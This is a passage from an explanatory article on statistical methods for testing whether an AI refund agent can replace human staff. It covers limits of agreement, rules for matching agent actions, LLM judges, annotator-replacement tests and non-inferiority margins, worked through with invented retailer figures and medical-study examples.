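If the agent also decides how much to refund, requiring an exact match is too strict, because $41 may be just as acceptable as $40. Many researchers have instead used the correlation coefficient *r*. But *r* equals 1 whenever the pairs of values lie on a rising straight line, even if the two values in each pair differ, so an agent that always pays twice what the staff would pay has a perfect correlation with them.

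Bland and Altman (1986), in *Statistical methods for assessing agreement between two methods of clinical measurement*, showed that two methods can correlate highly and still disagree substantially. They measured how fast 17 people could breathe out, using a large meter and a small one. The correlation was 0.94, but the small meter could read about 80 litres per minute below the large one or 76 above it, too much for clinical use. Correlation also depends on the spread of the cases. It was 0.88 among people below 500 litres per minute and 0.90 among those above. Both are lower than the overall figure because each group covers a narrower range, so they don't show that the meters agree less well within the groups.

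Bland and Altman proposed working with the differences instead. Suppose the retailer decides before the test that the agent's amount may differ from the staff's by up to $10 either way. It then looks at eight claims:

| Claim | Staff | Agent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $20 | $24 | +$4 |
| 2 | $35 | $27 | −$8 |
| 3 | $50 | $57 | +$7 |
| 4 | $64 | $65 | +$1 |
| 5 | $80 | $75 | −$5 |
| 6 | $100 | $110 | +$10 |
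| 7 | $125 | $123 | −$2 |
| 8 | $150 | $151 | +$1 |

The retailer first plots each difference against the average of the two amounts and looks for a pattern, such as larger differences on larger claims. There isn't an obvious one here. The mean difference is $1, so the agent pays slightly more than the staff on average. The standard deviation of the differences is $6. The *limits of agreement* are the mean difference plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations:

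1 ± 1.96 × 6, or −$10.76 to +$12.76.

If the differences follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), about 95% of them should fall between these limits. The limits go past $10 on both sides, so the agent fails, even though all eight differences were within $10 and the correlation was 0.99. If the agent had doubled every amount, the correlation would still be 0.99, but the mean difference would be $80.

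The retailer needs far more than eight claims to find out whether the true upper limit is below $10. By Bland and Altman's formula, the estimated limit has a standard error of √(3 × 6² / 8), or about $3.70, and its 95% interval runs from about $4 to $21.

*Statistical Methods Used to Test for Agreement of Medical Instruments* (Zaki, Bulgiba and colleagues, 2012) reviewed 210 medical studies from 2007 to 2009 and found that 85% used this method. Twenty of the studies relied only on unsuitable methods, such as correlation or a comparison of averages. Comparing averages fails because overpayments and underpayments cancel out.

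### Where the limits of agreement fail

The method assumes that errors are about the same size for small and large amounts. An agent might be $2 off on a $20 refund and $50 off on a $500 one, and a single pair of limits would be too wide for small refunds and too narrow for large ones. Bland and Altman recommend taking logarithms, which turns the limits into ratios. In a comparison of two ways of measuring how fast the heart muscle shortens, they found that one method could read from 20% below the other to 27% above it.

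Unequal variances cause a less visible problem. Suppose the staff's amounts are exact, and the agent's are right on average but vary at random. When the agent's amount is too high, both the difference and the average of the two amounts rise, so the points on the plot slope upward. The agent then appears to overpay on large claims even though it has no such bias. Taffé (2022) warns in *Use of clinical tolerance limits for assessing agreement* that the plot can also look flat when there is a real bias, and instead estimates the probability that a difference falls within the tolerance for a case of a given size. The tolerance may grow with the amount, for example $2 plus 5% of the refund. This approach needs more data because at least one of the two methods must measure the same cases repeatedly.

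Repeated cases also need care in the original method. If the retailer runs the agent five times on each claim and averages the amounts, the limits will be too narrow for the single-run amounts customers receive. Bland and Altman give a correction for this. When they averaged two readings from each breathing meter, the standard deviation of the differences was 33.2. Their correction raised it to 37.7, close to the 38.8 from single readings. A system's own variation also limits how well anything can agree with it, as the next section explains. Multiple claims from one customer are a separate problem because they aren't independent. The FDA's formulas likewise assume one sample per patient.

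If an agent is usually within a few dollars of the incumbent system but occasionally adds two zeros, the differences between them won't be normally distributed. Bland and Altman suggest checking for such long tails with a histogram, but a small sample may not contain any of these errors.

### What counts as a match for an agent?

Agents take several steps to finish a task, so the retailer has to decide which of them must match. Suppose a staff member looks up an order, checks the courier's record, refunds $40 and emails the customer. The agent checks the courier first, then looks up the order, refunds $40 and writes a different email. Depending on the rule, this is either a perfect match or a failure. Over all 10,000 claims, the results might look like this:

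| What has to match | Matching claims | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|
| Approve or refuse | 9,600 | 96% |
| Final state of the records, including the amount | 9,100 | 91% |
| Final state, and an email that a model judges equivalent | 8,700 | 87% |
| Same actions, in any order | 7,400 | 74% |
| Same actions, in the same order | 5,200 | 52% |

These numbers are invented, but agent benchmarks use rules from across this range. They compare an agent with a reference solution instead of an incumbent, which raises the same question of what has to match. *MCPEval* (2025) has a strict rule that requires the same tools, settings and order, and a flexible one that gives partial credit for similar enough settings and orders. *T1-Bench* (2026) passes an agent only if it makes every expected call with every expected setting and gets identical outputs. As defined, this rule ignores extra calls, so an agent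 that made every expected call and then paid the customer a second time would still pass.

Rules that prescribe an agent's steps penalise it for finding another good route. Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* advises against enforcing a rigid order on complex tasks for this reason. Many tests check only the final state. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) does this, following the older benchmark τ-Bench, and accepts any route that leaves the records correct. The paper acknowledges that this does not measure how efficient the agent was or how well it dealt with the customer.

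Checking the final state is harder in a shadow run, because the system blocks the candidate's actions and its records never change. The retailer would need a copy of the records for the agent to work on. Also, if a refusal changes nothing in the records, an agent that crashes on every claim matches the staff on all 500 refusals. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026) audited four families of agent benchmarks and found this kind of error, as well as good solutions marked as failures. Experts read the complete records of 496 tasks and disagreed with the official verdict on 92 (18.5%).

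Even a correct final state can hide a skipped safeguard. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* includes a sample test for a refund agent. It checks that the ticket is closed and the refund processed, and also that the agent verified the customer's identity, kept the refund to $100 or less and sent a confirmation. This seems a sensible compromise for the retailer, which could require the same final state and a short list of compulsory steps, and leave everything else to the agent. Such rules can still fail a good solution. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 "failed" a flight-booking task because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better result. (An airline might take a different view of the loophole.)

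### When a model decides what matches

Many teams ask a language model whether two emails mean the same thing. The agreement rate then depends on that model as well as on the agent.

Thakur and colleagues tested this in 2024 on an easy task. They had thirteen judges, most of them language models, mark nine other models' answers to 400 trivia questions, and compared the marks with those people gave. Most judges had high percent agreement with the human marks, but even some above 90% gave scores more than 10 points away from the human score. (On one set of yes/no marks the gap can't exceed the disagreement rate, so these gaps presumably involve agreement averaged over several models.) A lenient judge that wrongly passes 8% of answers and never wrongly fails one has 92% agreement but inflates the score by 8 points, because none of its mistakes cancel out. Some judges with poor agreement still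 ranked the nine models almost exactly as people did, because they were too harsh or too lenient with all of them. Such a ranking is enough to choose the best of several agents, but not to decide whether one agent's score has reached 95%.

Newer AI judges have other weaknesses. Norman and colleagues found that Qwen 3 8B gave almost the same verdicts every time it repeated a test, but often favoured an answer because of its position. In *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), AI judges assessing agents' use of tools agreed with one another 79.1% of the time when they could see the right answer and 92.6% when they couldn't. The paper attributes the higher figure to a prompt that narrowed the range of verdicts, not to real consensus. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, also rose, from 0.419 to 0.559, so it did not reveal the problem.

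The agreement rate also depends on the judge's instructions and on how much the judge sees. In *CIPO* (2026), a judge can answer "yes", "partial" or "no", and the headline success rate counts "partial" as a success. If a judge gave the retailer's agent 85% "yes" and 10% "partial", its agreement rate would be 95% if "partial" counted as agreement and 85% if it didn't. The judges in *CIPO* and *Choosing Before Acting* (2026) see only the first 500 characters of each tool's output, to keep prompts short. A judge with that limit could miss the line in a long courier record that decides a claim.

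Judges can also be inconsistent. Vaghasiya and colleagues ran one model-judged benchmark 23 times with the same setup and got scores from 57.9% to 76.8%. Variation that large would hide the difference between a 95% agent and a 96% one. They propose that ordinary software check facts first, such as whether a payment exists. A model would then judge only what software can't, such as tone, and couldn't overrule a failed check. Their benchmark works this way, and its verdicts matched experts' 95.5% of the time. That figure is itself a percent agreement, so it would help to know how often the experts said "pass".

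## How much disagreement would a good replacement show?

Two members of the retailer's staff will sometimes decide the same claim differently, and so will one person on two different days. This inconsistency limits how closely any agent can agree with them. Suppose that when staff decide a claim a second time, without seeing the first decision, the two decisions match 94% of the time. A candidate that copied the staff exactly, including their inconsistency, would also agree with them on 94% of claims. It would disagree with them on 600 of 10,000 claims and fail an acceptance test that required 98% agreement.

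An agent that always gives the answer staff usually give can match staff slightly more often than they match themselves. If staff give their usual answer to a claim with probability *p*, two of their decisions match with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)². This equals 0.94 when *p* is about 0.969, so the agent would agree with staff on about 96.9% of claims. No agent can do better on average, and the limit is lower if the inconsistency is concentrated in a few hard claims. For example, if staff were unanimous on 88% of claims and tossed a coin on the other 12%, they would still match themselves 94% of the time, but no agent could average more than 94% agreement with them. In both cases a 98% gate would reject every possible candidate.

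### Running the incumbent against itself

The retailer can find this limit by testing the incumbent against itself before setting a pass mark. If the incumbent is an older model, the retailer only has to run it twice on the same claims. A rule-based program repeats itself exactly, so a 98% pass mark is at least attainable. Testing people takes more care because they may remember the case. In *Equivalence of Anteroposterior and Frog-Leg Lateral Radiographs in Measuring Acetabular Index*, four doctors measured a hip angle on children's X-rays in two sessions at least four weeks apart, without seeing each other's measurements or their own earlier ones. Even experts don't repeat themselves perfectly. In *Elbow trauma in children*, eight radiologists read the same X-rays twice and scored 0.92 for agreement with themselves, where 1 would be perfect.

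For the retailer, comparing two staff members is more useful than comparing one person with herself, because the incumbent is the whole team and who gets which claim is largely chance.

The medical statisticians Bland and Altman proposed in 1986 that researchers comparing two methods should measure each subject more than once with each method. *A multivariate hierarchical Bayesian approach to measuring agreement* (Schluter, 2009) reports that by 2003 they were complaining that few researchers did so. In one dataset that Schluter reanalyses, two observers and an automatic machine each took three blood pressure readings from 85 people, so a researcher can check how consistent each one is and compare the observers with each other and the machine with either observer. *A scoping review of statistical methods for the analysis of method comparison* (Brousseau, Ivankovic and colleagues, 2026) points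 out that without repeats, nobody can tell whether two methods disagree or one of them is erratic.

Suppose two staff members separately decide the same 1,000 claims. They agree on 940, and each refuses 50. Each must then have refused 30 claims that the other approved, which leaves 20 that both refused. So when one of them refuses a claim, the other refuses it only 40% of the time. The refund agent in the previous section also refused 40% of the claims that staff refused, so it did as well on this measure as the second staff member in this example, even though its rate looked poor.

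### Interchangeability

Radiologists have a formal version of this comparison, for cases where no reference standard exists. *How to show that a new imaging method can replace a standard* explains it in two steps. Researchers first measure how often readers agree when they all use the current test, and then how often they agree when one reader uses the new test and another the current one. If the disagreements are about as frequent and of the same types, the tests are *interchangeable*. The usual measure is the *individual equivalence index*, which Obuchowski and colleagues described:

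index = candidate–incumbent disagreement − incumbent–incumbent disagreement.

An exact copy of the incumbent scores zero, and a positive index means that the candidate adds disagreement.

Suppose the refund agent also decides the 1,000 claims. Each claim has only two possible answers, so either all three decisions match or one differs from the other two.

| Decisions | Claims |
|---|---|
| All three agree | 930 |
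| Only the agent differs | 10 |
| Only the first staff member differs | 30 |
| Only the second staff member differs | 30 |

The agent agrees with each staff member on 960 claims, and they agree with each other on 940. The index is therefore 4% − 6%, or −2 percentage points. It also equals the number of claims on which the agent is the odd one out minus the average number for the two staff members (10 − 30 = −20 claims). The 95% interval runs from about −3 to −1 points, so the agent adds no disagreement. *MRI of non-specific low back pain and/or lumbar radiculopathy* tested a simplified scan and calculated such an interval by recomputing the index on 1,000 random resamples of its patients.

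Both an agent's index and its agreement rate get worse when the agent corrects the incumbent's mistakes. Suppose both staff members apply an outdated returns policy to 50 further claims, and the agent applies the current one. The agent is now the odd one out on 60 claims instead of 10, and its index rises to +3 points, although it has become more accurate. The index also doesn't distinguish between types of disagreement. If staff disagree with each other mostly over blurred receipts and the agent disagrees with them mostly over claims above $500, an index of zero would not show that the change is expensive.

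For refund amounts, the formula uses the mean squared difference. If two staff members' amounts typically differ by $6, and the agent's differ from theirs by $7, the index is 49 − 36 = 13. Taking the square root converts this back to dollars, about $3.60. In the hip study, which used this version, the two X-ray views would have counted as interchangeable if the upper 95% limit on the square root had been below 3 degrees.

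Several studies have compared AI systems with clinicians in this way. In *A formal validation of a deep learning-based automated workflow*, an AI system took 23 kinds of measurement from 602 heart ultrasound exams, and sonographers in a specialist laboratory took each measurement three times. The study's coefficient expresses the AI's extra disagreement relative to the disagreement among the sonographers. All 23 estimates were below zero, meaning that the AI differed from the sonographers less than they differed from one another. All the 95% intervals ended below 0.25, the limit set in advance, though an interval extending above zero would still allow the AI to differ slightly more than a person does.

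*Artificial intelligence for evaluation of magnetic resonance imaging-detected extramural vascular invasion* makes a looser comparison. An AI system and several radiologists looked for rectal cancer that had spread into nearby veins. The AI's kappa was 0.71 and 0.74 with the two senior radiologists, and 0.66 and 0.65 with the two mid-level ones. The study found no significant difference between the AI's agreement with the seniors and the seniors' agreement with their mid-level colleagues (*p* = 0.074). This does not show that the two are equal, because a study can easily miss a real difference, and the next section explains how a margin fixed in advance deals with that. (Utah made a similar claim about AI prescribing, that doctors agree with the AI as often as with each other, which a later section examines.)

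### The Alternative Annotator Test

Researchers who use language models to label data have the same problem as the retailer, because the people who normally do the labelling, called annotators, often disagree. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a test that ends in a plain yes or no. It needs at least three annotators and usually 50 to 100 cases that they have all labelled. For the retailer, with three staff members, it would go like this:

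1. Leave out one staff member and keep the decisions of the other two.
2. On each claim, calculate what share of the remaining staff the agent matches, and what share the absent staff member matches. Whoever has the larger share gets credit for the claim, and both get credit for a tie.
3. Subtract a cost allowance, ε, from the staff member's rate of credit, because the agent is cheaper. The agent beats her if its own rate is higher than what remains, by more than chance would explain.
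4. Repeat this for each staff member, with a correction for running several tests at once. The agent passes if it beats at least half of them.

Suppose the agent matches the others better than the absent staff member does on 6 of 100 claims, she does better on 9, and they tie on 85. Ties count for both, so the agent gets credit for 91% and she gets credit for 94%. An allowance of 0.15 lowers her rate to 79%, and the agent clearly beats her. An allowance of 0.05 lowers it only to 89%, and 100 claims are too few to tell whether the agent's 91% is really better.

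The result therefore depends heavily on the allowance. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 when the annotators are experts, 0.15 for trained workers and 0.1 for crowd workers, because experts cost more. When they varied the allowance for four language models, nearly every model passed on every dataset above 0.3, and nearly every model failed below 0.05. Some allowance is necessary because a candidate exactly as good as the humans can't be shown to be better than them. In their simulations, such a candidate passed at 0.2 with fewer than 50 cases, but did not pass below 0.1.

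They tried the test on six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and ten datasets with tasks such as rating summaries and describing skin lesions. On nine datasets, at least one model passed with some form of prompt. Success also varied within a task. On the skin lesions, every model tested passed on colour-related features, but the models struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders. A retailer might similarly find that its agent can replace staff on late deliveries but not on damaged goods.

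By this test, as Calderon and colleagues prove, the ideal agent always gives the majority's answer, even when the majority is wrong.

The basic version can also pass a system that always gives the same answer. On one dataset, annotators gave a summary the top score for consistency 89% of the time, so a model that always gave the top score would pass because most comparisons would be ties. The retailer's program that approves every claim would pass too. If each of three staff members refuses 5% of claims, and any two of them both refuse 2%, the program scores slightly better than each of them. It beats a staff member on the claims that she alone refuses and loses on those that all three refuse, and the first group is larger by 1% of all claims. Calderon and colleagues offer a correction that gives more weight to cases with rarer answers.

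### Replacing one member of a panel

The Alternative Annotator Test requires the same people to label many of the same cases, which is awkward for a retailer whose staff work in shifts. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, November 2026) presents a version without this requirement. It needs at least three human decisions on each case, but different people can make them for each case.

A computer draws a random sample of the cases, with replacement, and picks three human decisions on each. It then makes a second panel by replacing one of the three with the model's decision. For both panels it calculates Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that equals 1 minus the observed disagreement divided by the disagreement expected by chance. The computer repeats this several hundred times. The model passes if, in at least about 95% of the repetitions, the mixed panel's alpha is no more than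 a margin below the human panel's. For panels of three, the margin is

0.1 × (1 − human alpha),

so the model may increase the humans' disagreement by at most 10%.

The retailer's staff disagree on 6% of claims. With 5% refusals, chance disagreement would be 9.5%, so their alpha is 1 − 6/9.5, or 0.37. With a margin of 0.06, a mixed panel passes if its alpha is at least about 0.31. Adding the refund agent to the panel raises alpha to 0.44, because the agent disagrees with staff on only 4% of claims. Adding the program that approves everything lowers alpha to 0.17, so the program fails and the chance-corrected measure closes the loophole in this case.

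Omar and colleagues first checked the test in simulations where they knew the right answers. With 200 cases, it accepted 98% of models that were better than the humans and fewer than 5% of those that were worse. With 100 cases, it accepted 88% of the better ones. They then tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video, using 300 cases from each. With a standard prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset (35%). In 49 of those 71, panel members agreed with one another more when the model was on the panel than when it wasn't. When each model could use the best of up to five prompting methods, passes rose to 95, though some of the increase may be luck, since each model had several attempts at the same cases.

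Whether a model passed depended more on the task than on the model. Every model passed at judging the sentiment of restaurant reviews, but none passed on the loneliness dataset. On that dataset, the human alpha was 0.90, and the best mixed panel reached only 0.61 with the standard prompt.

One dataset of small photographs came with known correct labels, so Omar and colleagues could check whether the models that passed the test were also accurate. They tested 45 combinations of model and prompting method. Nine were at least as accurate as the average human, and eight of these passed. None of the other 36 passed. This is good evidence that the test can work, but the humans were 94% accurate on these photographs, and few workplaces have such clear questions and an incumbent that answers them so accurately.

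On nine datasets where both tests could be run, they gave the same verdict in 68 of 94 cases. On a dataset about irony, the newer test accepted nine models and the older one accepted none. On a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, the newer test accepted four and the older one accepted nine. Without correct labels, nobody can tell which test was right. A retailer that ran both and reported only the more favourable result would be cherry-picking.

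Both tests compare an agent with the staff as a whole, which can hide a problem with one group. When Omar and colleagues split the chatbot-safety annotators by age, education, gender and race, only one of the four accepted models passed in every group. The other three failed among Latinx annotators. If the retailer's two offices read the returns policy differently, an agent could pass by matching the larger office's reading.

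### When the incumbent is noisy

All of these methods make an inconsistent incumbent easy to replace, which is a serious weakness. If staff decided refunds by tossing a coin, they would agree with each other half the time, and any agent would agree with them just as often, even if it also tossed a coin. The same doubt applies to the retailer's result, since its agent did well partly because staff support each other's refusals only 40% of the time.

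Calderon and colleagues' results show how large this effect can be. On a task with 16 possible answers, where pairs of crowd workers agreed only 33% of the time, GPT-4o passed even though it matched the majority answer on 38% of cases. On another task, where pairs of experts agreed 66% of the time, it matched the majority on 68% of cases but did not beat any of the experts. The second task's small sample, about 80 cases per expert, may be part of the reason. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that someone could deliberately choose weak annotators, and they ask researchers to report how well the annotators agree with one another.

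One remedy is to compare the agent with several experts instead of ordinary staff. This makes the test harder to pass, and in Calderon and colleagues' simulations, models needed more cases to pass against more reliable annotators. But their rule of thumb also gives experts the largest allowance, which makes the test easier again. They recommend a smaller allowance when annotators are unreliable, whereas Omar and colleagues' margin grows with human disagreement so that the test can cover subjective tasks. For refund claims, Calderon and colleagues' approach seems safer, since most disagreements there probably come from mistakes or unclear rules rather than differences of taste.

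The baseline also depends on which people are compared. *Artificial intelligence fully automated analysis of handheld echocardiography in real‐world patients* measured human disagreement by comparing routine hospital reports with those of a specialist laboratory. Two specialist readers might well have differed less, which would have made the test harder for the AI.

Using an expert as the reference avoids some of this. Calderon and colleagues describe a variant for when only one expert is available, which compares both the agent and the ordinary staff with that expert. The retailer could have its senior examiner decide 100 claims and check whether the agent or a typical staff member matches the examiner more often. Disagreement among staff would no longer be enough to make the agent look good, but poor staff performance still could, since an agent that matches the examiner 70% of the time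 beats staff who match 65% of the time.

Omar and colleagues recommend using their test only when the human alpha is at least 0.2. Some minimum is needed because a model that answers at random can pass when the humans barely agree with each other. A panel of three contains three pairs. If a random model replaces one person, only the remaining human pair still agrees beyond chance, so alpha falls to about a third of its former value. When the human alpha is below about 0.13, that drop is smaller than the margin. In the simulations, which also had to allow for sampling error, a random model never passed when the human alpha was between 0.1 and 0.2, but it passed in 62% to 92% of runs when the human alpha was below 0.05.

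A floor of 0.2 keeps out random models but not bad incumbents. With 5% refusals, an alpha of 0.2 means that when one staff member refuses a claim, a second would refuse it only 24% of the time. The retailer's staff are well above the floor at 0.37, yet when one of them refuses a claim, another would probably have paid it. The retailer could set a higher floor, such as requiring a second staff member to uphold at least 80% of refusals. If its staff can't meet that, the returns policy may be unclear, and rewriting it before testing any agent would help customers even if no agent is ever used.

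## How is a pass mark set and tested?

Suppose the retailer tries its refund agent on 500 claims. The agent and the staff disagree on 20 of them, and the senior examiner sides with the agent on 8 and with the staff on 12. In this sample, the agent is 0.8 percentage points less accurate than the staff, with a 95% interval from −2.6 to +1.0. The interval includes zero, so a statistician would report "no significant difference".

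The same data also fit an agent that is 2.5 points worse than the staff, which would make 250 more wrong decisions in every 10,000, so a manager cannot conclude from them that the agent is as good as the staff. Small tests are also more likely to find no significant difference. On 50 claims, almost any agent would get that result. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (Brom and Weigang, 2026), which compares models that choose among options supplied by other software, reports such results as "no difference detected" and never counts them as equality.

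### Non-inferiority and equivalence

To show that the agent is good enough, the retailer first has to decide how large a loss it could accept. This is the *non-inferiority margin*, δ, and the retailer must fix it before seeing the results. Suppose it chooses 1 percentage point. With *c* for the agent's accuracy and *a* for the staff's, the two hypotheses are:

- null hypothesis: *c* − *a* ≤ −δ (the agent is worse by the margin or more)
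- alternative: *c* − *a* > −δ (any loss is smaller than the margin)

The null hypothesis here is that the agent is unacceptably worse, so limited evidence counts against the agent, whereas it would favour the agent in an ordinary test, where the null hypothesis is that there is no difference.

FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016) gives the usual rule for drugs. A new drug passes if the two-sided 95% interval for the difference excludes a loss as large as the margin. The retailer's agent would pass if the lower end of its interval were above −1 point. An agent exactly 1 point worse than the staff would pass 2.5% of the time.

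The agent fails the test on 500 claims because the interval reaches down to −2.6. On the 10,000 claims, it leads by 0.8 points, with an interval from about 0.4 to 1.2, so it passes easily. The whole interval is above zero, so the agent has also shown *superiority*.

An *equivalence* test uses two one-sided tests to rule out both that the agent is worse by δ or more and that it is better by δ or more. Brom and Weigang run each at the 5% level, which means the 90% interval must lie between −δ and +δ. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) is stricter and uses the 95% interval. The verdicts below are the same under both rules.

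| Agent's accuracy minus staff's | 95% interval | Non-inferior (1-point margin)? | Equivalent (±1 point)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.8 (the refund agent) | +0.4 to +1.2 | Yes, and superior | No |
| 0.0 | −0.4 to +0.4 | Yes | Yes |
| 0.0, from only 700 claims | −1.5 to +1.5 | Not shown | Not shown |
| −0.5 | −0.9 to −0.1 | Yes, though worse | Yes |
| −0.8 | −1.2 to −0.4 | Not shown | Not shown |

The refund agent fails the equivalence test because it might be more than 1 point better than the staff. An equivalence test, like a test of agreement, is better suited to checking a copy of the incumbent than a replacement that may improve on it.

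The fourth agent passes even though the test shows that it is worse than the staff. The FDA gives a similar example and warns that a non-inferior drug may not be "as effective or even nearly as effective" as the old one. A retailer that announces that its agent is non-inferior should therefore also state the margin.

### Agreement marks and accuracy margins

A rule that required 98% agreement would reject the refund agent, which agrees with the staff on 96% of claims and is more accurate than they are. (Utah's 98% and 99% marks for AI prescribing, which a later section examines, are agreement marks of this kind.)

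The advantage of an agreement mark is that the examiner doesn't need to find out who was right. The gap in accuracy can't be larger than the disagreement rate, so agreement of at least 99% proves that the agent is no more than 1 point less accurate and therefore meets the accuracy margin. The retailer would have to apply the mark to the lower end of the interval, so on 10,000 claims the agent would need observed agreement of about 99.2%. An agent that misses the mark may still be shown to meet the margin once the examiner has read the disagreements.

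Roh and Han (2026), in *CoVeR*, measured both agreement and accuracy for a search agent. After every search, the agent calls a second model to assess whether it has found enough evidence to stop. They added a lightweight check that skips this call when the evidence is plainly incomplete. The agents with and without the check stopped at the same point 91.0% of the time on one set of questions and 88.6% on another. Their accuracy was almost the same, at 30.4% against 30.5% on the first set and 18.7% against 18.5% on the second. The change would have failed a 98% pass mark for agreement on stopping decisions, even though it saved about two thirds of the calls with almost no loss of accuracy.

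### How many claims does the test need?

The number of claims depends on the margin and the disagreement rate, *d*:

*n* ≈ (*z*α + *z*β)² *d* / δ².

The formula follows from the standard error of the difference, which is about √(*d*/*n*) if the agent and the staff are equally accurate. For a one-sided error of 2.5%, *z*α is 1.96. For 80% *power*, meaning that an equally accurate agent passes 80% of the time, *z*β is 0.84. The margin δ must then be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors wide. Solving δ = 2.80 × √(*d*/*n*) for *n* gives the formula.

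With 4% disagreement and a 1-point margin, *n* is 7.85 × 0.04 / 0.01², or about 3,140 claims. The examiner has to read only the disagreements, about 126 files.

| Margin | Claims at 4% disagreement | Files for the examiner | Claims at 10% disagreement | Files for the examiner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 12,560 | 502 | 31,400 | 3,140 |
| 1 point | 3,140 | 126 | 7,850 | 785 |
| 2 points | 785 | 31 | 1,960 | 196 |

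The retailer can read *d* from the log of the shadow run before the examiner opens any files. But the number of claims it needs also depends on whether the agent is really as accurate as the staff, which it can't know in advance. If the agent is truly half a point worse, only half a point of the margin is left, and the retailer needs 12,560 claims instead of 3,140. If the agent is 0.8 points better, the retailer needs fewer than 1,000. At 80% power, even an equally accurate agent fails one test in five. Raising the power to 90% takes about 4,200 claims.

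### Many claims from one customer

The formula treats every claim as a separate piece of evidence. But if the agent misreads one of a customer's invoices, it will probably misread the rest. Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, gives the example of a researcher who simulates a network once, records a million packets and reports a sample size of a million, even though all the packets come from one run. When people use a system, Krishnamachari treats each user as one unit, however many events the user contributes.

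*Beyond Point Estimates* (Hong, Lim and Bae, 2026) adapts the non-inferiority test to such clustered cases. The method adds up the results within each cluster and estimates the uncertainty from the variation between clusters. For the retailer, each customer's score is the number of their claims that only the agent got right minus the number that only the staff got right. The agent's total lead is the sum of these scores, and its standard error is roughly the square root of the sum of their squares.

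If the 400 disagreements come from 400 customers, every score is +1 or −1, the squares add up to 400 and the standard error is 20 claims, as before. Now suppose that 20 of the agent's mistakes were forged claims from one fraud ring. The ring's score is −20, which contributes 400 by itself, and the sum becomes 780. The standard error rises to 28 claims, and the interval for the agent's lead widens to between about 0.25 and 1.35 points. The agent still passes. (Hong and colleagues assume that no cluster dominates the sample, and a ring that supplies half the variance puts some strain on that.)

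When planning a test, the retailer can multiply the sample size by the *design effect*, 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of claims per customer and ρ is the correlation between the results on two claims from the same customer. With five claims per customer and a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1.8 and the retailer needs about 5,650 claims. If the correlation were 1, a customer's second claim would add no information, and the retailer would need 3,140 different customers.

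### How medicine justifies a margin

Drug trials use non-inferiority tests mainly for an ethical reason. The FDA quotes ICH E10, an international guideline on choosing control groups, under which a placebo is generally inappropriate when an existing treatment prevents serious harm such as death. The trial must then compare the new drug with the old one, and the margin must be small enough that a new drug that passes would also have beaten a placebo.

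The FDA therefore works with two margins. The first, M1, is the whole effect of the old drug over a placebo, estimated from earlier trials. If the old drug cured 20 more patients in 100 than a placebo did, M1 is 20 points, and a new drug that loses less than that still does some good. The second, M2, is smaller and reflects how much of the old drug's benefit doctors think the new one must keep. *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, a study of registered and published trials, says trials typically aim to keep at least half of the effect. It also describes a limit based on the smallest loss that matters to patients, allowing for the new drug's other advantages, and says trials should use the narrower of these two limits.

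The retailer can reason in the same way. Its nearest equivalent of a placebo is the program that approves every claim unread. If the examiner would have approved 9,300 of the 10,000 claims, that program is 93% accurate, only 2 points below the staff, and would pass a large enough test under any margin wider than 2 points. Keeping half of the staff's advantage over the program gives a margin of 1 point. If an average mistake costs $40 and the agent saves 60 cents of staff time per claim, the retailer breaks even when the agent is 1.5 points less accurate than the staff, so the 1-point margin is the narrower of the two.

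Under a single margin on accuracy, fewer wrong refusals can still make up for more wrong approvals. In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) accept an update only if it is within the margin on every chosen measure and better on at least one. For a diagnostic program, the measures might be the share of sick patients it finds and the share of healthy patients it clears. With separate margins for valid and invalid claims, the program that approves everything would fail because it never refuses an invalid claim.

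### Criticism of margins

Choosing M2 takes judgment, which the drug industry objected to. According to Citeline's *Final Guidance On Non-Inferiority Studies Lacks Industry-Sought Changes*, companies complained that FDA's 2010 draft defined M2 vaguely and subjectively, and the final version offered no new definition. In *Comments on Draft FDA "Guidance for Industry"*, EFSPI, a European federation of drug-industry statisticians, objected that the draft seemed to require a different standard of proof for trials against an existing drug than for trials against a placebo.

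Others worry that margins are too generous. Doubling a margin cuts the required sample to a quarter, so researchers have a strong financial reason to choose a wide one. *Non-efficacy benefits and non-inferiority margins* reviews heart trials and finds "remarkable high" relative margins, above 1.5, in comparisons of stents and heart valves from different manufacturers. With a margin of 1.5, a new device could pass while causing almost 50% more bad outcomes than the old one. A wider margin may be reasonable if the new device has some other benefit, but many of these devices had no clear one. The review also warns against accepting such benefits on theory alone. Developers of dissolvable scaffolds for the heart's arteries expected them to cause fewer late clots than ordinary stents, but that benefit may not have existed. A retailer that accepts a loss of accuracy in return for saved staff time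 should measure the time saved.

Recent AI papers often base the margin on what their test can measure. Brom and Weigang use 2 points, which they say reflects the resolution of a 2,000-item test rather than the consequences of mistakes. They advise using a smaller margin where mistakes are serious. (By the formula above, 2,000 items can support a margin of about 1.3 points if exactly one of the two models is right on 4% of them.) Roh and Han also used a 2-point margin, which they fixed before their full run and which was close to the smallest effect they could expect to detect. Their agent passed all three non-inferiority tests at that margin, but at 1 point it would have failed the one whose interval ran from −1.2 to +0.8.

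Fixing the margin in advance stopped these researchers from picking one that suited their results, but it doesn't ensure that the margin is small enough. On the hardest of Roh and Han's three datasets, the original agent answered only 8% of questions correctly, so a drop of 2 percentage points would mean losing a quarter of its correct answers.

### A breast-screening trial

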